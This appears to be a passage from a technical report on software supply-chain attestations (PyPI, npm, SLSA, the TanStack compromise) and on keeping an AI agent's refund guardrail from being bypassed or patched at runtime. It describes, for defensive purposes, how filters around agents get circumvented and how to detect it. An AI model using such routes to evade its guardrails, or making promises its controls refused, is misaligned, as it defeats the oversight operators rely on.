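PyPI accepted signatures in PGP, an older format, for many years and then dropped them. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build the replacement, lists easier key handling and stronger cryptography among the improvements. PyPI can also verify the new signatures itself. It wants users to learn, for example, that "Alice signed for foo", not that a key with a long number did.

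Provenance is a record of the source, build system and steps that produced the package. A build attestation is that record signed by the build system.

| Evidence | What it ties the archive to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | One exact sequence of bytes | Who made the archive |
| Signature | A key or a named identity | Which source code went into it |
| Provenance | A source commit and a build system | Whether the source and the build were sound |

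### How a release gets its attestation

Many projects build their releases on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions, which follows a workflow, a file in the repository that lists the steps of an automated job. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets such a job sign a package without anyone having to store a private key. For `amount_tools`, the process would be:

1. A maintainer starts the workflow `release.yml`, which builds the archive on a machine that GitHub provides.
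2. GitHub gives the job an identity token, a short-lived credential that names the repository, workflow and commit. The standard behind these tokens is OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
3. The signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that binds the public key to the workflow's identity.
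5. The tool signs a statement containing the archive's name and hash, and then throws the private key away.
6. Sigstore enters the signature in a public log, where nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed.
7. The job uploads the archive and the attestation to the registry.

PyPI's technical documentation examines a real attestation for version 4.0.0 of a demonstration package, `sampleproject`. The statement contains the package file's name and its hash, which begins with `c23e447e`. The certificate names the file `release.yml` on the main branch of the project's repository. The certificate was valid for ten minutes on 6 November 2024, from 22:37:07 to 22:47:07 UTC, and the log entry is dated 22:37:08. Someone who obtained the private key an hour later couldn't have used it to sign a valid attestation, because the log entry would have been dated outside those ten minutes.

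To check the attestation, a user's software goes through five steps:

1. It downloads the archive and its attestation.
2. It checks that the certificate comes from Sigstore, was valid at the logged time and names the expected publisher.
3. It checks the signature with the public key in the certificate.
4. It computes the archive's hash and compares it with the hash in the signed statement.
5. It checks that the attestation is of a type PyPI supports.

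If any step fails, the software should stop. PyPI strongly discourages programmers from writing these checks themselves and points them to existing libraries, because the checks are easy to get wrong.

The hard part is knowing which publisher to expect. Sigstore issues certificates to anyone's workflow, so an attacker can produce a valid attestation for a package built from their own repository. The shop could look up the right repository in advance. It could also use trust on first use, accepting the first identity it sees and treating any later change as suspicious. Trust on first use would catch a stranger who takes over a package name, but not someone like the publisher of semantic-types, who could have signed the harmless and harmful versions with the same identity.

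### What npm and PyPI offer today

npm attaches two attestations to a package published with provenance. One links the package to its source code and build instructions, and the registry creates the other to confirm that an authorised user published it. According to npm's *Generating provenance statements*, the build has to run on GitHub Actions or GitLab's equivalent, on a machine in the cloud. The same page warns that provenance doesn't guarantee a package free of malicious code.

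npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes a green check mark on the package's web page, with links to the source commit, the workflow file and the record of the build. The command `npm audit signatures` checks a whole project. In npm's sample output, all 1,267 packages have a signature from the registry, but only 74 (5.8 per cent) have attestations. npm's manual mentions an error for missing attestations, yet the sample shows none for the other 1,193 packages. A team that wants to insist on provenance should test what the command does when there isn't any.

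PyPI has accepted attestations since November 2024. According to PyPI's *Introduction*, each file can have two: a publish attestation, which names the workflow that published the file, and SLSA provenance, which traces the file to its source. The rules for provenance are looser, since PyPI accepts it from any workflow in the project's repository. This is because projects often build a package in one workflow and publish it from another. A cautious user might want to accept only provenance signed by the project's usual workflow.

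npm and PyPI both encourage attestations through trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a named workflow and the project needs no stored password or token. npm then generates provenance automatically, and on PyPI the standard GitHub upload tool does the same, as Sigstore explains. When PyPI launched attestations, 20 of the 360 most popular packages had them, according to the announcement *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. That was two years ago, and default settings have probably raised the number a good deal since.

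Attestations can be useful even when nobody checks them during installation. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they helped investigators reconstruct an attack on Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* notes that Python's standard lock file can record attestation data, so users would notice if an attacker uploaded a release directly instead of through the usual workflow. This works only if a project's genuine releases have attestations. LiteLLM was still publishing with a stored token in March 2026, so its earlier releases presumably had no attestations, and the harmful releases would have looked normal without them.

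### SLSA's build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa") is a public specification that grades such evidence. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Build Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The package has provenance, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes to the package after the build |
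| 3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing each other and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

The difference between Levels 2 and 3 matters because a build runs a lot of code. The build machine might install a compiler, a test tool and a hundred small libraries to release `amount_tools`. At Level 2, any of that code may be able to reach the job's signing credential. At Level 3, a separate part of the platform observes the build and signs the record, so code inside the build can't forge it.

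Level 3 doesn't make the build's dependencies safe. If the test tool is malicious and alters the parser during the build, a Level 3 platform will still accurately record the commit and workflow and sign the result.

### The Source Track

The build levels don't cover how the source code came about. A maintainer could merge a harmful change alone at midnight and release it from a Level 3 platform the next morning. SLSA (2025) addressed this in version 1.2, released in November 2025, by adding Source Track. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels:

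- Level 1: the project keeps its code in a version control system.
- Level 2: the hosting platform preserves the full history and records who made each change, when, and under which rules.
- Level 3: the platform continuously enforces the project's own rules on its protected branches.
- Level 4: two trusted people agree to every change before it enters a protected branch.

The platform issues a signed summary for each commit that includes the commit's level. If a project suspends a rule, even briefly, it has to restart its claim from a later commit. Level 4 also requires approval of the final text, so an author can't get a change approved and then add another line.

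SLSA (2025) called the two-person rule for Level 4 controversial and explained that an earlier version had left it out for lack of agreement. Many libraries have only one maintainer, so they can't meet Level 4 however careful that maintainer is.

A Level 4 project may let a trusted robot merge changes without review by two people, and the specification gives Dependabot as an example. The project could therefore update its dependencies without anyone reading even the changed version number. The two-person rule also depends on who controls the accounts. The attacker who approved their own LiteLLM release in October could have approved a change to the source in the same way.

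### Requiring both kinds of evidence

Suppose the shop turns its refund check into a package of its own, `refund_guard`, and installs it from its internal registry. Before a server accepts a new version, it could apply a policy like this one, in an invented format:

```yaml
package: refund_guard
build:
  repository: shop/refund-guard
  workflow: release.yml
  branch: main
  minimum_level: 3
source:
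  commit: same as in the build attestation
  minimum_level: 4
  required_property: ORG_SOURCE_NO_BOT_MERGES
```

The build attestation ties the package to a commit, and the source summary ties that commit to a review. The server has to confirm that both refer to the same commit. Otherwise, someone could combine a package built from an unreviewed commit with the summary for a reviewed one. The last line closes the gap for robots, using a property that the shop would have to define and enforce itself. SLSA lets organisations add such properties to the summary if the names begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`.

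| Event | What the server finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uploads an archive from a laptop | No build attestation | Reject |
| Someone builds the package from a copy of the repository | The wrong repository | Reject |
| An employee merges a higher refund limit alone | A source level below 4 | Reject |
| Two employees approve a parser that misreads commas | Nothing wrong | Accept |
| A thief controls two employees' accounts | Nothing wrong | Accept |

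The shop can do this for its own package because it controls the repository and the build. It can't expect as much from `amount_tools`, since Imtiaz and Williams found that only about one in eleven popular packages had full review for every update they studied. The tools are also immature. PyPI accepts only its two types of attestation, so the shop would have to get source summaries elsewhere, and in April 2025 SLSA's software for producing them was an unfinished prototype. The specification defines Level 4, but its list of permitted values for the summary stops at Level 3.

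A realistic policy for outside packages would require a build attestation from the expected repository where one exists. For packages without an attestation, the organization would rely on reviewing each update itself.

### Valid attestations for malware

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. One of the packages had more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. All 84 versions had cryptographically valid attestations.

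The attackers didn't steal a stored npm token or change the workflow that publishes the packages, as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) explains. They got their own code into the real release process in three stages:

1. An outsider proposed a change to the project, and an automated job ran code from the proposal with the project's own permissions.
2. That code left harmful files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that later jobs reuse to save time.
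3. The next release job loaded the cache. The harmful code then took the job's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish.

Sigstore received a genuine token and issued genuine certificates. The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch. Users could not tell them from those on legitimate TanStack packages, and only the record of the build's outcome looked odd.

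The TanStack attackers stole and used a short-lived credential from npm's trusted publishing, although GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) had said such credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". A short lifetime still helps against a thief who finds a credential weeks later, as happened with LiteLLM's master key. It gives little protection against code already running on the build machine, since the TanStack attackers needed only six minutes to publish all 84 versions.

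The malware stole credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to infect more packages. The campaign reached guardrails-ai about five and a half hours later. Another victim, the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, received a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the attack affected the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

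TanStack has since turned off its caches and removed the type of job that ran the outsider's code, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard tool for fetching code to block the most common form of this mistake. The tool can't stop a job from fetching an outsider's code with a different command, and it doesn't yet cover every kind of event that can start a job.

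### Was SLSA Level 3 defeated?

Several reports said the malicious packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the claim to StepSecurity, which sells protection for build systems. If the claim were right, the highest SLSA build level would have failed to stop the kind of tampering it is meant to prevent.

The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. Level 3 requires a platform to prevent one build from putting false entries into a cache that another build uses, and to keep the platform's signing secrets out of the build's reach. TanStack's release process met neither requirement. SLSA argues that on a true Level 3 platform, the harmful files could not have reached the release job through the cache.

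SLSA has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its published requirements support it, since they included both kinds of isolation well before the attack. StepSecurity was wrong about the level but right about the more general point, which SLSA acknowledges in its reply, that provenance shows which process produced a package but not whether that process was behaving as intended.

If a specialist company misjudged the level, the shop could easily do so too. The safest course is for the shop to keep its own list of build platforms and the level each one actually meets. A project reaches Level 3 on GitHub by running its build through a shared workflow that its developers don't write themselves, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

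Level 3 would have blocked this route, but harmful code can enter a build in other ways. The compromised scanner in the March attack on LiteLLM arrived as an ordinary download, and isolating builds from each other doesn't prevent that.

SLSA also admits that a stricter check of the attestations wouldn't have helped. It usually advises requiring the expected builder instead of accepting any valid signature. Here that check would have passed, because the builder, repository and workflow were all the expected ones.

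Both of the jobs that published malicious versions ended in failure, because a test step failed while the malware was publishing the packages by itself. A failed release job shouldn't produce a release, so an alert for packages published during failed jobs would have revealed the attack within minutes. Standard SLSA tools don't check a job's outcome, but a user could, because npm's provenance page links to the build record. A team that waits three days before installing a release would have time to check it.

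SLSA estimates that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. The gain may have been smaller, since outsiders noticed the attack within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). TanStack's own systems raised no alarm. The warning sign also appeared partly by luck, because the malware broke the tests by accident. A more careful attacker would let the tests pass, and the job would finish normally.

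### Building the package again somewhere else

An independent party can test a build by building the package from the same source commit on its own machines and comparing the result with the published archive. The TanStack malware came from a cache that the independent party wouldn't share, so its build would have differed from the published package.

The comparison is easiest if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and instructions always produce the same bytes. Many builds aren't, because the archive may contain the build time, list its files in a different order each time, or depend on the compiler version. If two archives of `amount_tools` differ only in a recorded time, somebody still has to work out that the difference is harmless. This is usually manageable for a small library written entirely in Python, but much harder for the compiled libraries that run a guardrail's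 classifier.

Reproducible building is most advanced in Linux distributions such as Debian, where volunteers can reproduce most packages exactly. PyPI and npm don't require it. Google's OSS Rebuild project, which started in July 2025, rebuilds popular packages from PyPI, npm and Rust's registry. It ignores trivial differences such as compression and publishes signed attestations for the rebuilds that match the published packages. A company can install packages from a rebuilder it trusts instead of the original publisher, which protects it from a compromise of the original build but makes the rebuilder a target.

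Trying to rebuild from source would have revealed a problem in both LiteLLM attacks. In March there was no tagged source to build from, and in October the clean published source would have produced a different archive from the signed one.

A matching rebuild shows that the package came from its source, but not that the source is harmless. It can also miss a fault that both builds share. If the original project and the rebuilder both download the same compromised compiler, they may well produce the same compromised package.

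### Signed summaries

A guardrail with 80 packages could come with several hundred attestations, from different platforms and in different formats. Few companies have the staff to check them all. SLSA defines a verification summary to reduce this work. A verifier examines the build attestation, the source summary and perhaps a vulnerability scan, then signs one short statement that the package met a given policy, and users check only that statement.

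The shop could use this internally. When an employee approves a package for the internal registry, the registry runs all the checks and signs a summary, so each server only has to verify one signature from one known key. However, a mistake in the registry's checks, or theft of its signing key, would affect every server at once.

SLSA version 1.2 recommends but doesn't require a standard format for these summaries. The evidence that would go into them is still incomplete. Further tracks for dependencies and the build machine were in development when version 1.2 came out, and according to SLSA, a working group is still determining how the various attestation types can work together.

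### Signing a model

A classifier can be signed in much the same way as a package. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry body behind SLSA and Sigstore, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes with either a Sigstore identity or an ordinary key. For the shop's classifier, the list would cover the tokenizer and the template as well as the weights, so the check would fail even if someone changed only the template.

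A signature shows who released the files, which pinning doesn't. A stranger who took over the abandoned account `returns-lab` couldn't sign a new model with the original owner's identity. The shop would have to know that identity beforehand. It would also have to check the signature before loading the model, because the signing tool is separate from the software that loads it.

NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. Signatures don't help customers of hosted moderation services, who never receive the files. They also provide little information about how a model was made. An owner can sign a model trained on bad data, and a large model can't be quickly rebuilt for checking the way software can, because repeating the training is expensive and rarely gives exactly the same weights.

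### After the package loads

All of this evidence describes files before a program runs them. Even if every package on the shop's server came from a Level 3 build and Level 4 source, the faulty tracer could still wrap `check_action` in memory and let a 900-dollar refund through. Repeating the signature checks afterwards would not detect the change, because the files would be the same. Attestation of running code is a separate technique.

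## How can a running guardrail be protected from change, and how is a change noticed?

Checks on packages can't stop the faulty tracer, so the shop has to protect the refund check while it runs, or at least notice when something has changed it.

This problem is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that one of them would write a program to switch off its access controls. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes a defence called a reference monitor. This is a part of the system that compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what each user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

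- Always invoked: no program can get around the check.
- Tamper-proof: no program can change the check.
- Small enough to verify: people can analyse and test all of it.

Anderson applied these conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system mostly ran with that limit suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the check would not have met the conditions either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

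### The refund check against the three conditions

`handle` calls the shop's refund check, but any code in the same process can bypass it by calling the payment tool directly. Toyoda and colleagues measured gaps of this kind by making an agent program carry out 15 fixed actions while a sensor in the operating system recorded what happened. Seven of the actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials. Together, the agent program's own permission checks and a gateway in front of the tools checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. The experiment replayed set actions without a live model, so it shows that these gaps exist but not how often agents use them.

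The tracer shows that the refund check isn't tamper-proof either, and better code doesn't solve this. *Agenra* (2026) describes an action filter whose core is written in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove that a function does what they intend. Python code connects this core to the agent, and *Agenra* acknowledges that the connection doesn't isolate the filter from arbitrary Python code. A library could stop the agent from calling the proven core without changing the core itself.

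If any library in the process can change or bypass the ten-line check, a reviewer has to verify all those libraries as well as the check. Anderson similarly concluded that programs that escape the check become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same conditions. A Python process with a web server and some AI libraries can easily contain more code than GCOS III.

Commercial guardrails often have the same weakness. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks agents' actions against written policies. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes the toolkit's documentation as offering "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation", with the agents and the policy engine inside one process. The paper promotes a rival design, but Microsoft also assigns isolation to a separate layer of containers, network rules and access rights. A company that installs only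 the toolkit has to provide that layer itself.

### Giving the refund check its own service

The shop can meet the conditions much better by moving the check into a separate program, the refund service. It needs four things:

- Its own process, with only the few libraries it needs. The tracer, the charting package and `amount_tools` stay out.
- Files that the running service can't write to.
- Its own user account, so that programs running under the agent's account can't edit the service's files or read its memory.
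- Sole possession of the key that the payment provider requires for refunds.

The agent's program no longer has a payment tool. It can only send the service an order number and an amount in cents:

```python
LIMIT = 50_000      # 500 dollars, in cents

def request_refund(order, cents):
    if type(cents) is not int or cents <= 0:
        return "Refused: not a valid amount"
    with lock(order):
        if already_refunded(order) + cents > LIMIT:
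            return "Refused: an employee must decide"
        return pay(order, cents, key=PAYMENT_KEY)
```

The service adds up earlier refunds on the same order, so nobody can split a 900-dollar refund into two payments of 450. The lock makes the service handle requests for the same order one at a time. Without it, two requests that arrived together could both pass before the service recorded either payment.

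Suppose a library has patched the agent's process so that none of its own checks work:

| What the patched process does | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests 90,000 cents | The service refuses |
| Calls the payment provider directly | The provider rejects the call, which has no valid key |
| Requests 45,000 cents twice for one order | The service pays once and then refuses |
| Requests 40,000 cents for a jacket that arrived intact | The service pays |
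| Tells the customer that 900 dollars are on the way | The customer gets a false promise but no money |

The patched process can request a 900-dollar refund but can't issue one. The shop also has to cancel the old payment key, because the agent's process may have kept a copy. A network rule that stops the agent's machine from connecting to the payment provider would add a second barrier. In the experiment by Toyoda and colleagues, a rule like this blocked both direct network connections that the gateway had missed.

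Giving only the filter the credentials for the tools matters as much as running it in a separate process. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a filter that runs in its own process, between the model's program and the tools, and claims that it meets all three of Anderson's conditions. One of these, that the filter is always invoked, holds only if there is no other route to the tools. If only the filter has the credentials, another route does much less harm. *Airlock* (2026) explicitly guarantees that an agent that reaches the network without going through the filter still can't get the user's credentials.

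Anderson suggested something similar for the insecure computers of 1972. A system for answering database queries could be reasonably safe on them if users could only send queries. The remaining risk was that someone who had built or maintained the underlying software had left a hidden way in. The refund service has that risk too, because it depends on Python, an operating system and the payment provider's library, so it still needs the lock file and waiting period.

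The service also doesn't prevent false promises to customers. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) addresses these with a separate program that signs a receipt for each tool call, then compares the agent's reply with the receipts. If the agent announced a refund that had no matching receipt, the shop could hold back the message.

### What separation costs

The few published figures on delay come from a seller, Microsoft. It reports a median of 0.012 milliseconds for checking an action against one rule, 0.029 for a hundred rules and 0.091 for enforcing the policy. In systems spread over several machines, it estimates another 5 to 50 milliseconds for each message between agents, to verify identities and set up the connection. That estimate suggests the order of magnitude for a separate refund filter, though it isn't a measurement of one.

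A customer who has waited several seconds for a model's answer wouldn't notice another 50 milliseconds. A coding agent might send a thousand small commands in one task:

> 1,000 × 0.05 seconds = 50 seconds

That delay could be annoying, so a company might use a separate filter only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

Running a second program is probably the larger burden for a small shop. Somebody has to update and monitor it, and an employee has to handle refunds whenever it is down. More ambitious designs can be harder to run. Toyoda and colleagues also tested ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried. It checked just seven of the 15 actions and missed every tool call, although a filter in the kernel could in principle cover almost every route.

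A filter outside the agent also has less context. The refund service receives an order number and an amount, but not the conversation in which a customer described a torn sleeve. A filter in the kernel receives even less, mainly file names and network addresses. *Kairos* (2026) argues that an outside filter often can't tell whether an action is authorised, because that depends on what the user wanted and where the agent got its information. If the filter can only allow or block, it will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through.

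*Kairos* therefore adds the option of delaying an action until the filter has better grounds to decide. This is useful for payments and messages, which nobody can recall once they are sent. If the filter then refuses the action, it has to notify the agent, or the agent will continue as if the action had succeeded.

It is safer for the refund service to look up facts itself, such as the price of the jacket and whether the customer has sent it back, than to have the agent send the whole conversation with its request, because a patched agent could send a false conversation. The facts the service looks up can also be wrong. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised directory that supplies a wrong address to a filter, which then correctly applies its rule to that address.

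Requests that are each permitted can cause harm in combination. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) tests a separate filter that removes protected data before it reaches the agent. Four of the agent's final answers still contained an exact protected value that the agent had never received. In another trial, the number of rows left after filtering revealed something about the hidden ones. The refund service's running total prevents one such combination, but someone had to anticipate that combination to add the safeguard.

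### Protection inside one process

Not every check can have its own service, and some languages offer partial protection inside a process. For JavaScript, npm's *SES* describes a library that adds Hardened JavaScript, a proposed stricter form of the language. A call to `lockdown()` freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so a library can no longer assign a new function to `JSON.parse`. A call to `harden()` freezes one object and everything that can be reached through its properties:

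```javascript
import 'ses';
lockdown();

let limit = 500;
const guard = harden({
  check(amount) {
    if (amount > limit) throw new Error('Above the limit');
  },
  setLimit(value) { limit = value; },
});
```

Libraries can no longer replace `guard.check`, but any library that can reach `guard` can still call `guard.setLimit(5000)`, because freezing an object doesn't freeze the variables its functions use. The protection also starts only when the program calls `lockdown()`, so a library that loads earlier can change the built-in objects first. npm warns that a compromised bundler, a tool that combines a program's files into one, could undo the protection.

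SES can also run a library in a compartment, a separate environment with its own global names and, by default, no network access. The charting package could draw its charts there but couldn't reach `guard`. MetaMask, which makes cryptocurrency wallets, relies on SES to contain third-party code. Most JavaScript libraries work under these restrictions, but a team would have to test the ones it uses.

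Java's developers are restricting code-rewriting agents that attach to a running program. Java allowed this for monitoring tools, but some ordinary libraries began loading agents the same way without asking the program's owner. Pressler and Buckley (2023) explain in *JEP 451* that Java 9 stopped programs from attaching to themselves, so some libraries now start a second Java process that attaches to the first and loads the agent into it.

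A future version of Java will forbid loading agents into a running program by default, instead of only printing a warning. Owners have been able to forbid it themselves since Java 9 with the option `-XX:-EnableDynamicAgentLoading`. The restriction doesn't affect agents named in the start command, so a faulty tracer that the operators chose would still load. Testing tools are a common reason to allow agents to load while a program is running. MockK's *JEP 451 dynamic agent loading warnings (JDK 21+)* describes how that library's agent adds its own classes so that even Java's built-in classes can call them. A team can allow such loading on test machines and forbid it on live ones.

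### What Python's audit hooks can and can't do

Python has no comparable lock, but since version 3.8 it has had audit hooks, which *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed. These are functions that Python calls when a program does something worth recording, such as opening a file or importing a module. A hook can write a log entry, raise an exception to stop the operation, or end the process. Python provides no official way to remove a hook once it has been added.

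Hooks report only certain events. Dower's list includes one for patching classes, which would cover a change like the one semantic-types made to the Solana library. The events reported may differ between versions of Python, so the shop should test that a hook reports a patch before relying on it. Dower's description doesn't cover the tracer's change, which assigns a new function to a name in a module. Python also doesn't report when code replaces a whole module in the list of loaded modules.

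Hooks can still show how the tracer was loaded, because they report the import of `trace_tools`. They also report imports during Python's start-up, as *PEP 829* notes. A log entry showing that a tracing library loaded just before `refund_guard` would have been a useful clue.

Python's audit hooks offer little protection against deliberate attacks. *gh-87604*, a correction to the official Python documentation, warns that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. Security hooks have to be added in C before Python starts, and the owner also has to deal with modules such as `ctypes`, which let a program write anywhere in its own memory. Dower wrote that every earlier attempt to confine untrusted code inside Python had failed, so the proposal for the hooks aimed at detection.

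A related feature, the open-code hook, runs whenever Python opens a file to execute it. The shop could use it to refuse any file whose hash isn't on an approved list. This would stop a file someone edited after installation. It wouldn't stop the faulty tracer, whose file would be on the list, or code that a program builds from text while running.

In Dower's benchmarks, most programs ran between 5 per cent faster and 5 per cent slower with the audit feature built in but no hooks attached. Dower didn't measure how much attached hooks slow a program, which depends on what the hooks do.

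### Checking the guardrail at start-up

If the shop keeps its check in the agent's process for now, the program can at least confirm at start-up that the check works:

```python
def check_guardrail():
    bound = container.get("ActionFilter")
    if type(bound) is not RefundLimitFilter:
        sys.exit("Wrong refund filter")
    test = {"type": "refund", "order": "TEST-1", "amount": "900"}
    if not str(handle(test)).startswith("Refused"):
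        sys.exit("The filter let 900 dollars through")
```

The first half of the test confirms that the container supplies the strict filter. The same kind of check would help with NVIDIA's example, where any spelling other than "production" selects the development validator. The first half would miss the tracer, though, because the tracer leaves the filter's class in place and only changes what happens when the class calls `check_action`. The second half therefore sends a forbidden refund along the normal path. The order has to belong to a test account so that nobody gets paid if the test fails.

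Toyoda and colleagues required a similar test before each of their measurements, because a control can start without yet enforcing anything. They sent one action that the control had to refuse, and continued only after it had refused and the refusal had appeared in its log.

A start-up check can also miss changes made after it runs. The training page that replaced the shop's filter might load an hour after the program starts, and lazy imports can delay other changes. The shop should therefore run the check after loading everything it can, and repeat it while the program is in use.

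### Comparing the loaded code with a known hash

To check for a patched function, the program can hash the function in memory. Hashing its file doesn't help, because the patch doesn't change the file. Python compiles each function into simple instructions and keeps them with the function. If the tracer has wrapped the check, `refund_guard.check_action.__code__` gives the wrapper's instructions, and their hash differs from the one the shop recorded. The helper that makes a wrapper look like the original doesn't copy these instructions.

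The hash has to include a function's fixed values and the names it uses, because Python stores these separately from the function's instructions and a hash of the instructions alone would miss changes to them. A new version of Python may compile the same source differently, which would cause a false alarm until the shop records a new hash. If `handle` has its own copy of the reference to the check, the program has to examine that copy as well as the one in `refund_guard`.

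The hash also covers only one function. If something patches `parse_amount` or changes the limit, the hash of `check_action` stays the same. It is possible to compare every function and setting that a ten-line guardrail uses, but hardly possible for a classifier with its supporting libraries. Malicious code in the process could also change the comparison itself. A check from outside the process, which hardware isolation can provide, is harder to defeat.

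### Comparing decisions with payments

The shop can also find out what its guardrail did by comparing the filter's log with the payment provider's records. Toyoda and colleagues treat a control's log as a claim to be checked against the operating system's record, and they count a refusal as effective only if the forbidden action left no trace in that record. For refunds, the provider's records are better evidence than the filter's log because they list the money that moved.

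| Filter's log | Provider's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed 80 dollars | Paid 80 | Everything worked |
| Refused 900 dollars | Paid 900 | Something ignored the refusal, as the tracer did |
| No entry | Paid 900 | The refund bypassed the filter |
| Allowed 1.20 dollars | Paid 1,200 | The parser misread a comma |
| Allowed 80 dollars | No payment | The payment failed or is still under way |

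The two lists can be matched only if each refund has an identifier that appears in both. The comparison finds a problem only after the money has gone, so running it hourly is much better than running it monthly.

Someone who controls the filter can also try to alter its log to hide what they did. The filter in *Causality Laundering* makes this harder with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it. Changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on, unless the attacker also rewrites every later entry. *Airlock* sends evidence to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but no changes, so rewriting the local copy would not be enough to hide tampering.

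The methods complement each other. Here are five changes from earlier examples and what each method would find, assuming the start-up check runs after the change and the filter logs the amount it used:

| Change | Class of the filter | Hash of `check_action` | 900-dollar test through `handle` | Comparison with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tracer drops the exception | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
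| A test stub replaces the filter | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Someone types 5000 for 500 | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed |
| The parser misreads "1,200" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |
| A fast route skips `handle` | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |

The comparison with payments does not catch the wrong limit because the filter approved those refunds and the provider paid them. The test does not catch the parser's fault because "900" contains no comma. The shop could cover all five with the test and the comparison alone. The other two methods take little effort and help locate the cause.

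### How many test requests are enough?

A single test is enough if a changed filter lets everything through. Some changes affect only part of the traffic. Suppose a changed filter wrongly allows a share p of the forbidden test requests, and the shop picks each test independently at random. One test misses the change with probability 1 − p. All n tests miss it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the probability that at least one test reveals the change is:

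> P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a filter that wrongly allows 5 per cent of the forbidden requests, 60 tests give:

> 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 1 − 0.046 = 0.954

The shop therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of noticing. Solving the formula for n gives the number of tests needed:

| Share wrongly allowed | Tests for a 95% chance | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
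| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If the filter allows a small share p of the requests it should refuse, the shop needs roughly 3 ÷ p tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one get through. By the same rule, if 60 tests all end in a refusal, the shop can say with 95 per cent confidence that the filter allows less than about 5 per cent of such requests, but not that it allows none.

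The tests also take time to reveal a fault. On average, the shop needs 1 ÷ p tests to reach the first wrong approval, which is 20 tests when p is 5 per cent. With one test an hour, customers could exploit the fault for most of a day. With one every five minutes, the shop would notice after about an hour and 40 minutes.

The formula assumes that an unchanged filter refuses every test, which is true of the refund limit but not of a classifier, which always misses some harmful messages. If a classifier normally misses 10 per cent, 60 tests produce about six misses. A changed version that missed 15 per cent would produce about nine, but an unchanged one produces nine by chance often enough that the result would not be reliable evidence of a change. Comparing a classifier's scores on a fixed set of messages is better, as with a hosted moderation service.

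The tests also need to be independent. The refund check gives the same answer to the same request, so sending "900" sixty times counts as only one test. The shop should vary the amount, how it is written, the customer, the type of order and the route the request takes.

### Changes that no test triggers

In the formula, p describes the test requests, not the shop's real traffic. If a change depends on a condition that never occurs in the tests, p is zero:

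> 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0

Adding more tests doesn't help if none of them can trigger the fault. The comma fault is an accidental example. If every test amount is below 1,000 dollars, none contains a comma and all the tests pass, even if the parser misreads every larger refund. If half of the test amounts contain a comma that the parser misreads, p, the chance that a single test finds the fault, rises to 50 per cent, and five tests have about a 97 per cent chance of finding it. Tests also miss the tracer that runs only on the live server if they are run anywhere else.

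The shop can add conditions it knows about to its tests, and replay old requests that the filter refused, which include combinations nobody thought of. This is unlikely to be enough against a deliberate change aimed at one target, like the one in event-stream. If a changed filter allowed large refunds for one of the shop's 200,000 customers, and each test used a random customer, the shop would need about 600,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding the change. Comparing refusals and limits with the provider's records would find it after the first payment.

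Anderson had the same objection to teams that test a computer's security by trying to break in. Breaking in proves there is a flaw, but if they fail, the owner still doesn't know whether the computer is secure. This is why the reference monitor has to be small enough to verify. Someone who reads the refund service's few lines can find a condition that singles out one customer, even if no test ever uses that customer's account.

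## Can an outsider verify which guardrail ran?

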